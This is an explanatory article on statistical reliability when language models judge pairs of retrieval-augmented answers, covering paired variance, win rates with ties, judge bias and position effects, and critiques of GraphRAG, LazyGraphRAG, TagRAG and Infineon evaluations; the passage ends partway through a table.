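# Language models as judges of retrieval-augmented answers: paired comparisons and their statistical reliability

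## How a language model compares two retrieval-augmented answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection before answering a question, so it can draw on private or recent documents that were not in its training data. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their retriever turned the question and 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with related content close together. It then fetched the pieces nearest to the question, and a second model wrote the answer from the question and those pieces.

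Builders of a new RAG system want to know whether its answers are better than those of a simpler system, the baseline. The simplest baseline is a language model with no retrieval, which answers from what it learnt in training. Lewis and colleagues call this closed-book answering. A stronger baseline is plain vector retrieval, which just fetches the nearest passages. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) call it vector RAG in *From Local to Global*. Teams that already run a product usually compare it before and after a change, such as a new prompt, retriever or underlying model. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out the statistics for that case. The baseline determines what a win shows. For example, beating a closed-book model shows that documents help, but plain vector retrieval might have beaten that model too.

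Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written with retrieval and the other without. The evaluators found the retrieval-based clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other in 7.1%. But people are slow and costly, and broad questions have no answer key that a program could check against. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied using a strong language model as the judge instead. GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) attributes the spread of such judges in RAG evaluation to their low cost, their speed and their ability to write out their reasons. According to *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), RAG systems are increasingly compared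 by showing a judge two answers and counting how often each system wins.

### One question, from prompt to table

Edge and colleagues compared vector RAG with GraphRAG, which first organises a collection of documents into a graph and summarises the graph's parts. One of their questions about a collection of news articles was "Which public figures are repeatedly mentioned across various entertainment articles?" GraphRAG's answer was organised by sector, with headings for actors and directors, musicians, athletes and influencers. The vector RAG answer named Taylor Swift, Travis Kelce, Britney Spears and Justin Timberlake and gave details on each.

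The judge's prompt contained the question, the two answers under the labels 1 and 2, and the definition of a single criterion. It asked for a short explanation and a number: 1 or 2 for the better answer, 0 if the two were "fundamentally similar and the differences are immaterial". The prompt did not include the news articles, so the judge had no means of checking either answer against them. Edge and colleagues recorded a win as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, which gives these rows for the question:

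| Criterion | Judge's choice | GraphRAG | Vector RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Answer 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Diversity of perspectives | Answer 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Empowerment (helps the reader judge the topic) | Answer 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Directness | Answer 2 | 0 | 100 |

The first answer won on comprehensiveness and lost on directness because it was broad. Edge and colleagues expected this and had included directness as a control, because they would have suspected the judge if one method had won on all four criteria. A more generic prompt, such as the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has the judge choose the better response and lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth together. The verdict then depends on how the judge happens to weigh these criteria, which can't be determined from the number in the table.

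Edge and colleagues ran each comparison five times and averaged the results, counting a win as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0. A question on which GraphRAG won three times, tied once and lost once would score 70. They then averaged the scores over 125 questions. On comprehensiveness for the news articles, the version of GraphRAG that uses only the broadest summaries scored 71.76, against 28.24 for its opponent.

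### Formats, and two meanings of "paired"

The procedure just described is side-by-side judgement, in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt. Zheng and colleagues set out two alternatives. In separate scoring, the judge grades each answer alone, for example from 1 to 10. In scoring against a reference, the judge also receives an example of a good answer.

Comparing answers side by side takes many judgements when there are many systems, since ten systems make 45 pairs. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores may miss small differences and may shift more when the judge model changes. A reference answer helps most on questions the judge handles poorly. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

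Reference answers are hard to find for RAG. Microsoft's *AutoE* (2025), a software tool for such evaluations, can compare two answers side by side or score an answer against a reference. Its worked example has no ground-truth answers, so it uses the output of another RAG system, LazyGraphRAG, as the reference. A high score there means agreement with LazyGraphRAG, which may be wrong. The two methods can also be combined. *M³KG-RAG* (2025) gave its side-by-side judge a reference answer to try to reduce the judge's bias toward long answers.

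There is little direct evidence on which format is better. In a test on Romanian in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), separate scoring by Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 86% of the time, and side-by-side judgement agreed with them 90% of the time. The first figure measures agreement on faithfulness to the sources and the second on relevance to the question, so the gap may have nothing to do with format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that forcing a choice can produce unreliable winners. When GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers separately, they differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, well within chance. When asked to choose, the same model still picked winners, and on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner changed when the judgement was repeated.

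The word "paired" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the literature on judges, a pairwise comparison puts two answers in the same prompt. In statistics, paired data are two measurements on the same unit, in this case the same question. Scoring two systems separately on the same 100 questions therefore produces paired data, even though no prompt contains two answers. Judging the two answers to each question side by side is paired in both senses. Scoring one system on last month's questions and the other on this month's is not paired in either sense.

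### Why the same questions help

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains paired comparisons with an exam analogy. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

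In symbols, let A and B be the two systems' scores on a question. The variance of their difference, a measure of how much it moves around from question to question, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both systems tend to do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions. Take five invented questions, each answer scored separately out of ten:

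| Question | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Var(A) is 6.5, Var(B) is 5 and the covariance is 5.5, so Var(A − B) = 6.5 + 5 − 11 = 0.5. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and its long-run value, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions. With pairing, it is √(0.5/5) = 0.32 points. Ignoring the pairing drops the covariance and gives √(11.5/5) = 1.52 points, which would make A's one-point lead look like it could easily be due to chance.

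Real scores are less closely correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between systems. Each system's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and the covariance is 1/24. Miller mistakenly reports that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half the unpaired variance. Halving the variance reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of questions. The result also fits Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of very many pairs of models, that the paired variance roughly equals the variance of one model alone.

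Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the scores of two RAG systems may be less correlated than those of two general models. If one system is strong on narrow factual questions and the other on broad thematic ones, the covariance may be close to zero or negative. The paired formula is still correct, but pairing no longer reduces the standard error, and with a negative covariance the unpaired formula would understate that error.

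A side-by-side verdict already represents the difference between answers A and B. There are no separate scores to subtract, so the analyst works directly with the variance of the verdicts.

### Win rates, ties and 60 wins in 100

Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, the suite of tools that includes AutoE, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The win rate is the average score over questions, so two equal systems should come out near 0.5.

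Quite different results can give the same win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, 60 wins and 40 losses give 0.60, and so do 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses. The second result is less noisy, with a standard error of 0.02 against 0.049, because most verdicts are close to the average. The number of ties also depends on the rules. The Romanian test asked for a binary preference and so allowed none, while Zheng and colleagues also call a tie when the judge changes its verdict after the answers swap places. A report should therefore give wins, ties and losses separately.

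Suppose a judge compares two systems once on each of 100 questions, and the new system wins 60 and loses 40. The null hypothesis is that neither system has an advantage, so each question is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Here that means 60 or more wins for either system, which has a probability of 0.057. This is slightly above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that the two systems are equal, which also depends on how plausible an advantage was beforehand.

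The effect size is how large the advantage is: here a win rate of 0.60, or ten percentage points above even. A confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out the usual formula for a proportion, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096, or 0.504 to 0.696.

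The "95%" means that over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true value. This interval excludes 0.5 although the p-value is above 0.05, because the interval formula uses the bell curve as an approximation, while the p-value is calculated from exact coin-toss probabilities. An exact interval runs from 0.497 to 0.697 and includes 0.5. With 100 questions, whether a result is "significant" can therefore depend on the method, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against the approximation for fewer than a few hundred questions.

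Statistical significance depends on the number of comparisons as well as the effect size. Winning 6 of 10 comparisons, 60 of 100 or 600 of 1,000 is the same effect size, a 60% win rate, but the p-values are 0.75, 0.057 and less than one in a billion.

### Three sources of error

The first source of error in the win rate is the sample of questions, because another 100 questions would have produced a different win rate. The second is randomness in the judge, which can give the same two answers a different verdict on a second run. The third is systematic bias, such as a bias towards longer answers, which recurs on every run.

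Miller's treatment of repeated answers carries over to repeated verdicts. Let V be the variance between questions, R the average variance between repeated verdicts on one question, K the number of repeats, n the number of independent questions and b the bias. The expected squared error of the win rate is then

b² + (V + R/K) / n.

Repeating the judge's verdict on each question reduces only R. In one of Miller's examples, R is twice V, so two verdicts per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Five verdicts on each of 100 questions still count as only 100 independent observations, and an analyst who treats them as 500 will get a confidence interval that is too narrow. Adding questions reduces both V and R, but not the bias, which doesn't depend on the number of questions.

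Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge's bias gives one of them a long-run win rate of 0.55. With 100 questions, the interval is about 0.45 to 0.65, and the analyst will usually, and rightly, decline to name a winner. With 10,000 questions, it is about 0.54 to 0.56, and the analyst will confidently name a winner even though the systems are equally good. Schultzberg notes that more tasks only make the biased estimate more precise. Schultzberg also separates two kinds of judge error. Errors that are equally common on both systems' answers change the scale of the measured effect but not its direction, while a difference in accuracy between the systems can make the effect point the wrong way.

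Changing the judge gives some idea of how large the bias is in practice. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another's answers, as well as their own, to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 ± 0.15, which tied it for first place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same model 5.99 ± 0.23 and ranked it last. Using ten times as many questions would shrink those margins to about a third but would not remove the two-point gap. A judge's strictness biases a comparison only when it is stricter with one system than the other, because a deduction applied equally to both doesn't change the difference between their scores.

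Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgements to measure how much judges disagree about particular systems. When answers were scored separately from 0 to 5, the smallest difference between systems that could be detected with one judge and 30 questions was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set. With unlimited questions, it would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points. Comparing answers side by side in both orders almost removed the disagreement, which is a reason to use that format.

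Agreement between judges is limited evidence that they are correct, however, because they may share a bias. If every judge prefers long answers, they will agree even when the longer answer is worse. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they would not detect a bias shared by their whole panel. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats a judge's correctness as separate from its reliability and as requiring outside ground truth. Microsoft recommends comparing a system with itself as a simple check, looking for a win rate near 0.5. This check would also miss a preference for long answers, because the answers on both sides have the same typical length.

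## Comparisons published by the builders of retrieval systems

Much of the published evidence on RAG systems comes from their builders, who choose the questions, the criteria and the rival systems, and usually run those systems themselves. Many builders of graph-based systems follow a pattern that Edge and colleagues set with GraphRAG in 2024.

### The GraphRAG evaluation

Existing question sets mostly test whether a system can find a particular fact. Edge and colleagues wanted questions about a whole collection, so they had a language model write them. To keep the test fair, they gave the model a short description of the collection instead of the documents. The model invented five kinds of user, gave each user five tasks and wrote five questions for each task, for a total of 125. One invented user of a podcast collection was a technology journalist studying how industry leaders view regulation,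 and one of the resulting questions was "Which episodes deal primarily with tech policy and government regulation?" No real user asked any of these questions, and they were all broad, the type on which Edge and colleagues expected vector RAG to be weak.

The comparison used two collections, podcast transcripts of roughly 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and news articles of roughly 1.7 million. It covered six systems. Four were versions of GraphRAG, each using summaries at a different level of detail. The fifth was vector RAG. The sixth, called direct summarisation here, processed all of the source text in batches and merged the partial answers, without a graph. Six systems make 15 pairs, so four criteria and two collections gave 120 pairwise comparisons. Each covered 125 questions judged five times, for a total of 75,000 verdicts.

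These are the win rates against vector RAG, in per cent:

| Criterion | GraphRAG, podcasts | GraphRAG, news | Direct summarisation, podcasts | Direct summarisation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 72–79 | 72–79 | 83 | 80 |
| Diversity | 75–81 | 62–71 | 82 | 67 |
| Empowerment | 43–51 | 43–51 | 58 | 53 |
| Directness | 35–40 | 41–46 | 44 | 46 |

Edge and colleagues report comprehensiveness win rates over vector RAG of 72–83% for podcasts and 72–80% for news, but these ranges include direct summarisation, which uses no graph and has the top figure in both collections. Most of the advantage over vector RAG therefore seems to come from reading the whole collection, which direct summarisation also does. Comparing GraphRAG with direct summarisation isolates the effect of the graph, and the gains there are smaller. The best GraphRAG version had comprehensiveness win rates of 57%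 for podcasts and 64% for news. The version with the broadest summaries was level on podcasts, at 50%, and its 56% on news was not statistically significant. Its main advantage was that it needed over 97% fewer tokens per question than direct summarisation.

As expected, every version of GraphRAG lost to vector RAG on directness, the control criterion, in both collections. This result and the near-even scores on empowerment show that the judge did not favour GraphRAG's answers on every criterion. Edge and colleagues used a language model to analyse the judge's explanations for empowerment, and according to that analysis, specific examples, quotes and citations mattered most.

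The control does less to rule out length bias. The judge is prompted to compare answers on comprehensiveness by how much detail they provide, and on directness by how clear and concise they are. It could produce the same pattern of wins and losses by calling the longer answer comprehensive and the shorter one direct, without weighing the content of either.

### The tests behind the win rates

The scores did not follow a bell curve, so Edge and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require one. For each question, the analyst takes the difference between the two systems' average scores, then drops the zeros and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring sign. Suppose five questions give differences of 100, 60, 40, −20 and 0. Without the zero, the ranks are 1 for −20, 2 for 40, 3 for 60 and 4 for 100. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 9, and the only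 negative difference has rank 1. If neither system had an advantage, each sum would be 5 on average. The test calculates how likely an imbalance at least this large would be by chance.

Edge and colleagues appear not to have counted the five repeats of each question as independent observations. Their published test statistic for the 83% win rate is 8.85 standard errors from zero. It would have been above 16 if they had counted all 625 verdicts separately.

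The GraphRAG paper also corrects for the number of comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 will be significant even when no real differences exist, so a table with 120 tests should contain several false alarms. The Holm–Bonferroni correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 tests, it multiplies the smallest by 15, the next by 14, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. For example, on diversity for podcasts, GraphRAG's most detailed version beat its broadest version by 56 to 44. The uncorrected p-value, about 0.009, was the ninth smallest of 15, so the correction multiplies it by 7, giving 0.065, which is no longer significant.

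The arithmetic implies that the correction covered only the 15 pairs within one criterion and one collection, not all 120 comparisons. Correcting for all 120 would probably leave some of the borderline results no longer significant. The wins over vector RAG on comprehensiveness would remain significant, because even the weakest had an uncorrected p-value below one in a billion.

Edge and colleagues describe repeating each judgement five times, but they do not describe swapping the order of the answers. Even if they did swap it, five repeats cannot be split evenly between the two orders, so position bias could have affected the results.

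### Counting factual claims

Edge and colleagues then checked the verdicts with a measure that didn't depend on preferences. They used Claimify, a tool based on a language model, to break every answer into simple factual claims. For example, a sentence saying that California and New York both introduced incentives for renewable energy contains two claims. After removing duplicates, they had 47,075 claims, or about 31 per answer. They used the number of claims in an answer as a proxy for comprehensiveness, and the number of groups of similarly worded claims as a proxy for diversity.

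The claim counts support the main result. On news articles, the broadest version of GraphRAG averaged 34.2 claims per answer, compared with 25.2 for vector RAG. On podcasts, the averages were 32.2 and 26.5. Direct summarisation and every version of GraphRAG produced significantly more claims than vector RAG. The diversity results were less clear, since on news articles only the broadest version of GraphRAG beat vector RAG regardless of how strictly the claims were grouped.

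The counts do not support the smaller advantage over direct summarisation, since no difference between the two approaches was significant on either measure. On news, one of the intermediate GraphRAG versions had a 62% win rate against direct summarisation for comprehensiveness, but its answers contained slightly fewer claims on average (31.6 against 32.9). The judge's preference reflected either something that a count of claims misses or something other than the amount of information, such as organisation or style.

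Edge and colleagues also compared the two methods question by question. They reduced the five verdicts on each question to one label by majority vote and checked whether the winner also had more claims. It did in 78% of cases for comprehensiveness and in 69–70% for diversity. These figures exclude questions on which the judge had no settled preference, meaning the vote produced a tie or no majority, which left only 33% of comparisons for comprehensiveness and 39% for diversity. For comprehensiveness, the vote therefore produced a winner that also had more claims in about a quarter of all comparisons.

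This check has two further limits. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so a judge biased towards length would often agree with the count. An invented claim also adds as much to the count as a true one. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing how often the systems fabricate information would strengthen their analysis.

### LazyGraphRAG and BenchmarkQED

Microsoft next used the design for LazyGraphRAG, a cheaper system that skips the advance summaries and uses the language model mostly after it receives a question. The company's November 2024 blog post, *LazyGraphRAG*, reports results on 100 generated questions about 5,590 news articles. Half of the questions were local, with answers contained in a few passages, and half were global. The judge compared answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment, but no longer on directness, the control criterion.

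In June 2025 Microsoft released BenchmarkQED and tested LazyGraphRAG again. The new test used 1,397 health-related news articles and 200 generated questions, 50 in each of four classes. The classes ranged from narrow questions, such as why junior doctors in South Korea were striking in February 2024, to questions about themes across the collection. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers six times on comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and relevance. The order of the answers alternated, and Microsoft requires an even number of trials so that each comes first equally often.

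LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons with other systems, and all but one of the wins were statistically significant. The total matches three configurations of LazyGraphRAG, eight rival systems and four classes of question. If the comparisons were counted that way, each used 50 questions and averaged the four criteria together. The 96 wins are also far from independent, because many of them share the same questions and LazyGraphRAG answers, and GPT-4.1 judged them all. If GPT-4.1 is biased toward LazyGraphRAG's writing style, that bias could have affected all 96 results.

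A follow-up test gave vector RAG a context window of a million tokens, enough to hold most of the collection. LazyGraphRAG still had the higher win rate on every criterion and class of question, and its advantage was statistically significant everywhere except in the relevance of answers to the narrowest questions. Microsoft explains that vector RAG performs best on such questions, and that LazyGraphRAG's answers to them may still be much more comprehensive. Relevance comes closest to a control among the four criteria, because a broad answer to a narrow question can include material the user did not ask for, but Microsoft did not present it as a criterion on which LazyGraphRAG should lose.

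Microsoft's software has since added a method in which the judge checks each answer against a list of specific statements it should contain. *Pairwise Scoring Configuration* documents this method alongside side-by-side judgement, which uses four trials by default. The method measures whether particular content is present, so padding an answer does not raise its score. Its value depends on who writes the statements and whether they are right. Because several statements about one answer are not independent, the software offers an optional test that shuffles the systems' labels for whole questions at a time.

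### Other builders' versions

LightRAG, a graph-based system whose builders also reported high win rates, became a second model for later evaluations. *PathRAG* (2025) uses the same settings and reports win rates against LightRAG. On comprehensiveness, these ranged from 55.2% to 63.7% over six sets of questions. The percentages fit counts of 123 to 125 verdicts per set, such as 69 wins in 125 for the lowest and 79 in 124 for the highest. By the coin-toss calculation, the p-value is about 0.28 for the lowest and 0.003 for the highest. Five of the six p-values are above 0.05, so those results are weak evidence individually. Overall, though, the judge preferred PathRAG in about 430 of 745 verdicts, which would be very unlikely by chance if the questions were independent.

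*TagRAG* (2026) uses a stronger version of the design. Its builders generated 125 questions for each of four collections, had three models from different companies judge every pair in both orders, and averaged the six results. This guards against position bias and the quirks of any single judge, but the average doesn't show how much the judges disagreed. The criteria were comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and an overall verdict, again without directness.

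TagRAG's overall win rate against GraphRAG was between 62% and 91%, depending on the collection. The main results table has no confidence intervals or significance tests, and this omission matters more when win rates are close to 50%. Against MiniRAG, the strongest competing system, TagRAG won 57.5% overall on legal texts. With 125 questions, the 95% confidence interval could be as wide as 49% to 66%, though averaging six verdicts per question may narrow it.

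The choice of opponent matters at least as much. TagRAG and its rivals ran on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. TagRAG beat GraphRAG 76% of the time on average and LightRAG 87%, but it beat Qwen3-4B without retrieval only 61% of the time. Against Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, also without retrieval, it won 45.5% of the time. These figures suggest that some of the rival systems did no better than the small model alone. TagRAG's builders note that LightRAG extracts only a sparse graph when it uses a small model. Beating a system under those conditions is weaker evidence than beating it when it runs on the kind of model it was designed for.

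### An industrial case: Infineon

*Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) compares two versions of an assistant that Infineon, a semiconductor manufacturer, built to answer staff questions about its products. The simpler version searched with the user's question. The other, RAG-Fusion, had a language model write four variations of the question, searched with each and merged the results. The documents came from a 117-page product guide. Four language models wrote questions from its pages, with 23 questions from Infineon staff as examples, and the researchers selected 200 of the generated questions.

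GPT-4o judged the answers side by side. Unlike the judge in the GraphRAG evaluation, it also received the relevant passages that the systems had found, so it had some means of checking the answers. These were the results, in per cent of questions, with three methods of search:

| Search method | RAG-Fusion wins | Ties | Simpler version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 49.0 | 36.5 | 14.5 |
| Vectors | 37.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
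| Both combined | 43.5 | 36.0 | 20.5 |

If a tie counts as half a win, RAG-Fusion's win rates are 0.67, 0.59 and 0.62. The reported ties also show that with vector search, the two versions tied more often than either won.

Rackauckas and colleagues then ranked all six combinations with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each competitor has a rating, and the expected score of A against B is

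1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After each game, a competitor's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between its actual and expected scores. *MRAG* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses the same approach to rank GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with and without retrieval. Every system there starts at 1,000 and the multiplier is 40, so a win against an equal opponent is worth 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 20 points.

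Elo ratings are convenient when there are many systems, but they discard the results of individual pairings, so they can rank one system above another even when neither clearly won their direct comparison. In the Infineon study, RAG-Fusion with keyword search came first with a rating of 571, and RAG-Fusion with combined search came second with 550. When the two were compared directly on 200 questions, the second-placed system won 70 (35%) and the first-placed system won 61 (30.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

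Infineon's experts also rated answers on relevance, accuracy, completeness and precision, where precision meant addressing the specific product in question. They found RAG-Fusion's answers more complete (p ≈ 0.01) but less precise (p ≈ 0.04). Rackauckas and colleagues tested each of the four criteria separately. A Holm correction for the four tests would raise these p-values to about 0.04 and 0.12, so the loss of precision is less certain than the gain in completeness.

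The judge's prompt for the side-by-side comparison included comprehensiveness, completeness, depth and level of detail among its criteria. Rackauckas and colleagues think the judge probably favored completeness over precision, and they note that the simpler version wrote shorter answers. They conclude that they can't confidently call RAG-Fusion's answers better in general. Precision might matter more to a salesperson who needs the specification of one sensor.

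They also report a moderate correlation of 0.56 between the model's ratings and the experts', where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. That figure comes from scoring answers separately on the four criteria. It supports the side-by-side verdicts only indirectly, because those came from a different prompt.

### How much a builder's win rate can establish

Papers that introduce benchmarks for language models seldom report statistical tests like those Edge and colleagues ran. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Language models served as judges in 17.1%. The survey was not about RAG, so the rate of statistical testing among builders of RAG systems could be higher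 or lower.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant difference where none existed. The tiny p-values for GraphRAG's comprehensiveness are good evidence that the same judge would prefer its answers to vector RAG's on more questions of the same kind, but not that readers would, because no readers took part. Infineon's comparison did include experts, and the system they preferred depended on the criterion.

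These reports also don't rule out answer length as an explanation for the advantage. A system that searches more widely has more to write about, so better retrieval tends to produce longer answers. In one pair of answers that Microsoft published about choosing health insurance, LazyGraphRAG's answer has roughly 750 words without its citations, and vector RAG's has roughly 450. The longer answer contains more information, including specific deductibles and enrolment dates, and a reader might well prefer it. But vector RAG might also have covered more if its prompt had asked for 750 words. To find out how much of the advantage comes from retrieval, a builder would need to give both systems the same target length and check that they kept to it.

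## Experiments that change the order of the answers or the baseline

A win rate reflects everything that influenced the judge, including which answer came first in the prompt. An experimenter can isolate the effect of order by asking the judge to compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks a different winner, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, because the answers haven't changed. A judge that tends to favour the answer in one position has position bias.

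Repeating the original prompt shows how often the judge's verdict changes through randomness alone. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests judges of edited images. In that study, the model Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed and 10.5% when the same prompt was repeated, so randomness explains only a small part of the reversals.

Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge's bias adds 15 percentage points to the win rate of whichever answer comes first. The new system will win 65% of comparisons if its answer always comes first and 35% if it always comes second. Averaging the two orders gives the correct rate of 50%. An experimenter who always puts the new system first and gets 65 wins in 100 will calculate a p-value of about 0.004 and report an advantage that doesn't exist. Comparing a system with itself can expose the same problem, as one re-test did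 with LightRAG.

### Measuring position bias

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges by swapping the order of the answers, and collected over 150,000 judgements on 22 tasks. The tasks came from MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and DevBench, a set of software development problems. The judges compared answers from each of about 40 systems with those of a fixed baseline.

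Repetition stability, one of the study's three measures, is the share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one, averaged over prompts. If a judge answers A, A and B to the same prompt, it scores 2/3 on that prompt. The best judges scored above 0.95, but even a judge that chose at random between two options would average 0.75 with three repeats.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. Preference fairness shows which place benefits when it doesn't. Let r be the number of inconsistent pairs that lean towards the second place, p the number that lean towards the first, and n the number of all pairs. The published formula weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1, but the weights cancel and leave

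(r − p) / n.

A negative score means the judge favours the first answer, and a positive score means it favours the second. The 65–35 example could come from a judge that decides 70 of 100 questions on content, choosing the first and second answers equally often, and picks the first answer in the other 30. Its position consistency would be 0.70 and its preference fairness −0.30.

These are some of the results:

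| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku usually repeated its verdict when the prompt stayed the same, but its verdicts were consistent on only 23% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. On the rest, it nearly always leaned towards whichever answer came second. Repeating the prompt without swapping the answers would have made it look like a reliable judge.

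The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer 72% of the time. When it judged summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), 329 of its verdict pairs depended on order, and 273 of those favoured the second summary. A team therefore can't correct its own win rate by subtracting a judge's published bias.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the two systems were close in quality. They measured the quality gap by how far a system's win rate was from 50%, counting each inconsistent pair as a tie. This method creates part of the pattern itself, because ties pull win rates toward 50%. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% count as half a win each, so no system can have a win rate above 80%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*,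 avoided this problem by taking the quality gaps from a published leaderboard. In three of their four groups of three models, both judges were most consistent when comparing the two models furthest apart in quality. The finding therefore seems to be real, and it means that position bias matters most in close comparisons, where a few points can change the winner.

Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes had 21 models judge every pair in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). On MT-Bench, the distance was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest agreement with itself on repeated prompts, at 0.992.

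A distance near zero means only that the judge has no overall preference for either position. A judge that favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would also score zero, so the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is also useful. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed fewer verdicts on the harder set. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

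Long, open-ended texts can be even harder to judge consistently. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 11 judges each compared 500 pairs of research proposals in both orders. Ten were consistent on 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, but GPT-4o was consistent on only 45.0%, well below its results in the table above.

### The swap applied to RAG and GraphRAG

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers when comparing retrieval systems. Plain vector RAG and two versions of GraphRAG generated summaries in answer to queries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts, and ODSum-story, a collection of stories. The local version of GraphRAG retrieves details about particular entities along with low-level summaries, while the global version retrieves only high-level summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 judged the summaries' comprehensiveness and diversity in both orders.

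The table gives GraphRAG's win rate against vector RAG, in per cent, when its summary came first, when it came second, and on average:

| Version and collection | Criterion | GPT-4o: first / second | GPT-4o: average | GPT-5.4: first / second | GPT-5.4: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, QMSum | Comprehensiveness | 97 / 12 | 54 | 44 / 12 | 28 |
| Local, QMSum | Diversity | 91 / 82 | 87 | 62 / 38 | 50 |
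| Local, ODSum-story | Comprehensiveness | 62 / 26 | 44 | 47 / 23 | 35 |
| Local, ODSum-story | Diversity | 63 / 55 | 59 | 56 / 44 | 50 |
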